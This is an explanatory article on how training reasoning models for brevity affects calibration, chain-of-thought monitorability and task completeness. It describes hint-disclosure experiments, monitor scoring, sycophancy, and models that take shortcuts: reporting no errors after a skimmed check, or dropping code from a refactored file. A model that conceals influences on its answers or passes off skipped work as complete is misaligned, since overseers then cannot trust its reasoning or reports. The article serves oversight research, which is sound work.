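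Unfinished responses can distort the comparison. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats them as a separate outcome, because accuracy among finished responses describes only part of a model's behaviour. Suppose the starting model finishes 60 of 100 responses, states 90% confidence in each and gets 51 right. Its ECE on those 60 is 5 points. After training, it finishes all 100, still with 90% confidence in each. Its results on the original 60 are unchanged, and it gets 16 of the other 40 right. ECE rises to 23 points, although the model may have been just as overconfident on the other 40 before training. If a higher limit would take too much compute, the developer should compare calibration only on problems that all three models finish, and report the unfinished share beside it.

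Small samples also inflate ECE. In a bin of 25 responses with a true accuracy of 75%, even a perfectly calibrated model shows an average gap of about seven points between confidence and measured accuracy. With 400 independent responses, the gap is under two points. Resampling whole problems, as for accuracy, gives a confidence interval for the difference in ECE between models.

If only ECE has worsened, relabelling the stated confidence on held-out problems may be enough. If AUROC has fallen or the model is guessing near the limit, the developer should retrain with a smaller penalty or apply it only to correct responses, then run the test again.

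## Checking shortcuts and the written reasoning

A model can reach a correct answer, with well-calibrated confidence, for bad reasons. It may choose a diagnosis because the user mentioned a colleague's opinion, or pass a programming test by exploiting a flaw in it. Often only the written reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, shows this. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that a monitor, a second model that looks for such influences, did much better in almost every setting when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and final answers.

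A length penalty could make the reasoning less useful for this purpose. A sentence such as "the user seems to want option C" rarely helps a model reach the right answer, so a reward for brevity favors leaving it out. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the research paper that accompanies OpenAI's page, lists length penalties among the reasons to expect reasoning to become harder to monitor. But the penalty doesn't depend on what the reasoning says, and ordinary mathematics problems contain no outside influence to disclose. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether disclosure falls.

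### How the hint test works

Most of the experiments plant an influence and check whether the model reports it:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Keep the responses in which the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those responses disclose the hint's influence.

If 200 answers out of 1,000 move to the hinted option and 60 of those responses disclose the hint, the disclosure rate is 30%.

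This rate has two weaknesses. A few answers would have changed by chance even without the hint, and those responses have nothing to disclose. A trained model may also follow the hint on different questions from the starting model, so the two models' rates are calculated from different sets of responses.

OpenAI's researchers use a score called g-mean² that deals with the first weakness and also counts false alarms. A monitor reads only the reasoning and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. The score is

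D × √(N₀ × N₁)

D is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags, divided by the share that the hint must have caused, and it cannot exceed 1. N₀ is the share of responses to prompts without a hint that the monitor correctly does not flag. N₁ is the same share for responses where the model saw the hint but gave another answer.

Suppose a model picks the hinted option 50% of the time with the hint and 10% without it. The hint then caused at least 40 of every 50 hinted answers, or 80%. If the monitor flags 60% of all hinted answers, D is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. With N₀ at 0.96 and N₁ at 0.90, the score is 0.70. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

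### Opposite results from the same penalty

Arora and Zanette reported that models disclosed hints less often after training with their length reward, which gives longer correct answers lower scores. They tested the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and counted a response as disclosing the hint if it contained keywords such as "Stanford" or "professor".

In a short project in early 2026, two researchers used the same reward and reached the opposite conclusion. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B on about 2,400 of Arora and Zanette's mathematics problems, then tested them on 5,000 questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, with several kinds of hint. They had another model judge whether the reasoning gave the hint as a reason for the answer, rather than searching for keywords. By this measure, disclosure rose with stronger penalties and more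 training steps.

The pair also scored the models that Arora and Zanette trained. They reproduced the earlier results within the margin of error on all but one model when they used the keyword count. But disclosure in the same models rose as the penalty got stronger when they used the stricter measure, so the definition of disclosure explains much of the conflict.

A response that says something like "the professor prefers C, but I should work it out myself" and then answers C counts as disclosure under the keyword count but not under the stricter measure. In a hypothetical set of 100 responses that followed the hint, 40 might mention it in this way before training and another 20 might openly rely on it. If training changed those numbers to 15 and 30, the keyword count would fall from 60 to 45 while the stricter measure would rise from 20 to 30.

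Stated reliance is closer to what a reader wants to know, since a response that mentions the professor and then denies relying on the remark is misleading. A bare mention still has some value because it shows a careful reader where to look. Unlike the keyword count, the measure of stated reliance depends on a judge. If the judge spots a stated reason more easily in 300 words than in 3,000, shorter responses will seem more open even when they are not.

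Moving the hint between the beginning, middle and end of the question also changed the keyword rates considerably, and the pair had to try several positions before they matched the earlier results. Comparisons between studies that placed the hint differently are therefore unreliable.

### Whether shorter responses explain the increase

Disclosure could have risen simply because shorter responses disclose more, in which case the penalty would only have changed the mix of lengths. To test this, the pair sorted Qwen3-4B's hint-following responses by length and calculated

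expected disclosure = sum over lengths of (share of the trained model's responses at that length) × (starting model's disclosure rate at that length)

For the model trained with the strongest penalty, about 59% of the increase remained after this adjustment. Within each length band, models trained with a stronger penalty also disclosed more.

The adjustment matches responses by length but not by question. The trained model may use only 500 tokens on a question that took the starting model 2,000, so the 500-token band compares the trained model's responses to harder questions with the starting model's responses to easier ones. Comparing the models only on questions where both followed the hint would be a better control.

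In a separate test, each model was asked directly whether the hint had been a significant input. The question was asked in both a positive and a negative form, because models tend to favour either yes or no. Where the original reasoning had mentioned the hint, the trained model was more likely than the starting model to admit using it. This was true even when the trained model was given the starting model's reasoning instead of its own, so differences in the text cannot fully explain the result.

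Nobody knows why a penalty applied to mathematics would have this effect. The pair looked at how often the models wrote "wait", a sign of reconsidering. Among responses of similar length, the models disclosed the hint more often in those that used the word more. But the penalty made the word rarer during training, which should have reduced disclosure.

### Three penalties and an outside monitor

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition problems with truncation, the Kimi k1.5 penalty and L1's exact budgets. In testing, they prompted the L1 models to use 512, 1,000 or 3,000 tokens. The monitor was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which read only the reasoning.

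One test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model helped with a decision after seeing the user's views, either in a short profile or in raw material such as emails. Detection scores for the trained models were at most 0.08 below those of their starting models, although some trained models wrote 70% less. Even the shortest reasoning usually opened with a summary of the user's profile and related the answer to it.

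The other test added a misleading sentence to 150 medical exam questions, saying that most colleagues, or most doctors, favoured one of the wrong options. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less on g-mean². But with L1 at 512 tokens, all three lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. When Qwen3-8B gave the suggested answer at this budget, the monitor judged that the reasoning had ignored the misleading sentence in 40% of responses, compared with 6% before training.

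The reduction in length relative to the starting model predicted these losses better than absolute length did, with a correlation of 0.68 across all settings. Absolute length was a poor guide. For example, Olmo3-7B at the 512-token budget wrote more than Qwen3-8B trained with truncation, but it scored 0.49 while Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

The three L1 budgets are different length requests to the same trained model. On Qwen3-4B, asking for 3,000 tokens instead of 512 recovered most of the lost monitorability. Much of the loss in the worst result therefore seems to come from asking for very little text, and the untrained model might lose as much if it were held to the same length. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test that. They also had no model trained on the same problems without length pressure, so ordinary reinforcement learning could account for some of the changes.

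Their related-work section describes a less favourable result from Kaufmann and colleagues, who predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this prediction in toy tasks. The penalty they tested applied only above a fixed length, as *DAPO*'s does.

### Reasoning that no longer predicts the answers

Reasoning can name an influence and still be a poor guide to what the model will do next. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this with tasks such as predicting diabetes from a patient's record. A predictor model saw one patient, the trained model's answer and its reasoning, then guessed the trained model's answer for a similar patient. The measure is

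gain = (accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For the untrained Qwen3-8B, the reasoning raised the predictors' accuracy from 68.3% to 77.8%, which is 30% of the possible improvement. Each table cell gives this gain, followed by consistency, the share of ten repeated answers that match the model's most common answer.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B |
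|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% / 89.1% | 29.8% / 90.9% | 38.4% / 91.9% |
| Truncation | 29.0% / 87.9% | 29.6% / 91.3% | 38.5% / 91.5% |
| Kimi k1.5 penalty | 23.0% / 84.9% | 33.1% / 90.9% | 29.7% / 88.8% |
| L1, 512 tokens | 24.6% / 88.0% | 30.6% / 89.4% | 21.5% / 84.7% |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 24.3% / 87.1% | 26.4% / 89.3% | 21.3% / 84.4% |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 26.4% / 86.2% | 25.3% / 87.8% | 20.3% / 83.2% |

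The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 trained settings, but eight of those 11 come from the three L1 models, so the loss is less general than the count suggests. Truncation caused little loss, and the Kimi k1.5 penalty raised the gain on Qwen3-8B while shortening its reasoning by 65%.

The team estimates that less consistent answers account for more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings. If a model answers the same question differently each time, no explanation lets an observer predict its answers.

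After L1 training, Olmo3-7B's diabetes predictions no longer reliably followed its written reasoning. Before training, the model answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After training, with 1,000 tokens requested, it still described glucose as the main risk factor, but it answered yes in 91% of samples for diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal ones. The gain on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

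A larger budget didn't fix this. All three L1 models were less consistent at 3,000 tokens than at 512, so developers can't assume that asking for longer reasoning will undo every effect of length training. They would detect the problem by measuring agreement among repeated answers, which the calibration check already requires.

### Why longer reasoning is easier to monitor

OpenAI built 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Some contained planted hints, while others required the monitor to identify the method a model used or predict whether it would cheat. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model at high reasoning effort could match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, though it needed more computation.

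As with calibration, comparing effort levels can't show whether training a model to write less will make it harder to monitor, because the training may also change what the model writes at a given length. In the two-person project, for example, Qwen3-4B's disclosure rate peaked in about the same range of lengths before and after training with the penalty, but was higher at all lengths after training.

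OpenAI also tracked monitorability through two of its large reinforcement learning runs. On average, it rose in the early steps and changed little afterwards, but it fell in some cases. On science questions with a hint that gave away the answer, for example, monitorability fell as reasoning became shorter during training. This result is more relevant to length penalties, but the runs did not compare training with and without a penalty, so they can't show its effect. OpenAI lists limits on reasoning length as a possible cause of harm but did not test them.

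Follow-up questions take little extra compute and are a useful safeguard when a model already writes briefly. OpenAI's researchers asked models whether a hint had affected their answers, keeping the original reasoning in context. This improved monitorability, especially at low reasoning effort. The reasoning behind the follow-up answer helped the monitor more than the answer alone did.

### What would decide between the results

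The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect disclosure.

| | Arora and Zanette | Two-person project | Lewis-Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B and 7B | Qwen3-4B, Nemotron-Nano-8B, and Arora and Zanette's models | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Olmo3-7B |
| Training problems | 3,200 in mathematics | About 2,400 of the same | 2,223 in competition mathematics |
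| Length pressure | Shorter correct answers score higher | The same | Truncation, L1, Kimi k1.5 |
| Counted as disclosure | Keywords from the hint | Stated reliance on the hint | A monitor detects the influence |
| Result | Less disclosure | More disclosure | Little change, with a clear loss at the tightest budget |

The amount of shortening doesn't explain the pattern. The two-person project cut Qwen3-4B's output by about 85%, compared with roughly 70% in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' shortest setting, and still found more disclosure. The type of penalty may matter, because the Kimi k1.5 rule, the closest of the three to Arora and Zanette's reward, usually did little harm. The choice of measure may matter as much as the type of penalty.

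A decisive experiment would apply every measure to the same responses:

1. Use the three models from the calibration check, but instruct the starting model to be brief.
2. Give all three the same questions with the hint in the same place, and sample each question repeatedly with and without the hint.
3. Score every response by keywords, stated reliance and an outside monitor. Have people label a few hundred, so that errors by the judge on short and long responses become visible.
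4. Compare disclosure on the questions where all three models follow the hint.

If keywords become rarer while the monitor detects the hint as often as before, the penalty has removed mentions that carried little information. If detection falls relative to both comparison models, the penalty has made the reasoning harder to monitor. If detection falls only relative to the model trained without the penalty, a short prompt would have reduced it just as much.

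The developer should also record how often the hint changes the answer, because its undisclosed influence can grow even if the rate of disclosure stays constant. After training with the Kimi k1.5 penalty, a claim about what most doctors diagnose raised Olmo3-7B's chance of choosing the suggested wrong answer by 39 percentage points, compared with 25 points before training. If the reasoning disclosed 80% of that influence in both cases, the undisclosed part would rise from 5 to about 8 answers in 100. The effect of sycophancy did not increase in this way, staying within 0.03 of the starting model's in 22 of 26 settings and falling in the other four.

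### Shortcuts on long, tedious tasks

A model can also save tokens by doing less of the work. The two-person project gave Qwen3-4B a 2,500-token text with one misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the errors. The starting model was right in 94 of 100 attempts, usually after going through the text word by word. After 100 training steps with a length penalty strength of 0.4, it was right in 84.

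In eight of the 16 failures, the trained model decided at the start to check whole paragraphs and reported no errors. The other eight are close to the starting model's six failures, so the shortcut accounts for most of the decline. Asking the trained model to work step by step made it check word by word again. The ten-point drop is about 2.3 standard errors, which is reasonable evidence for this one text. But comparing the trained model with the starting model does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the rest of the training.

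The pair also used a code refactoring benchmark in which the model must turn one method of a class into a standalone function and return the complete revised code. They sampled 50 responses per task from a more heavily penalised model. Accuracy fell sharply on two tasks. The model wrote the new function correctly and copied the class up to where the method had been, but often stopped there and left out the rest.

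None of the missing methods needed any changes. When the two researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need an edit, accuracy recovered completely. They conclude that the model still did the essential part and skipped only the copying. That reading is generous if the user asked for a complete file, because replacing the old file with the new one would delete working code. A judge model could not predict the omission from the reasoning, so a developer needs to check the output itself.

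Refusals also became terser. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, blunt refusals rose by roughly 3 to 8 percentage points in three models, compared with training without a penalty, while refusals with an explanation became less common. The share of requests that the models complied with changed only slightly and in different directions, so the penalty seems to have affected how the models refused more than whether they refused.

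In ordinary chat, the pair found almost no difference. They gave 100 single-turn requests from WildBench, a collection of real user conversations, to versions of Qwen3-4B trained with and without the penalty. A judge saw only the final answers and rated them for confident falsehoods, confusion, hostile tone, and too much or too little information. A sample of 100 is large enough to reveal only large changes. If 10% of answers had a given fault, the difference between the two models would have a standard error of about four percentage points.

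Zeng and colleagues report less reassuring results. They found that several methods of shortening reasoning often reduced safety, resistance to hallucination and multilingual performance, with a different pattern for each method. Their own variant of preference training, which took safety and reliability into account, shortened reasoning by 19.3% with much smaller losses. A developer should therefore test the particular model and penalty in use, and include some long tasks whose completeness a program can check, such as counting errors in a document or returning a complete file.
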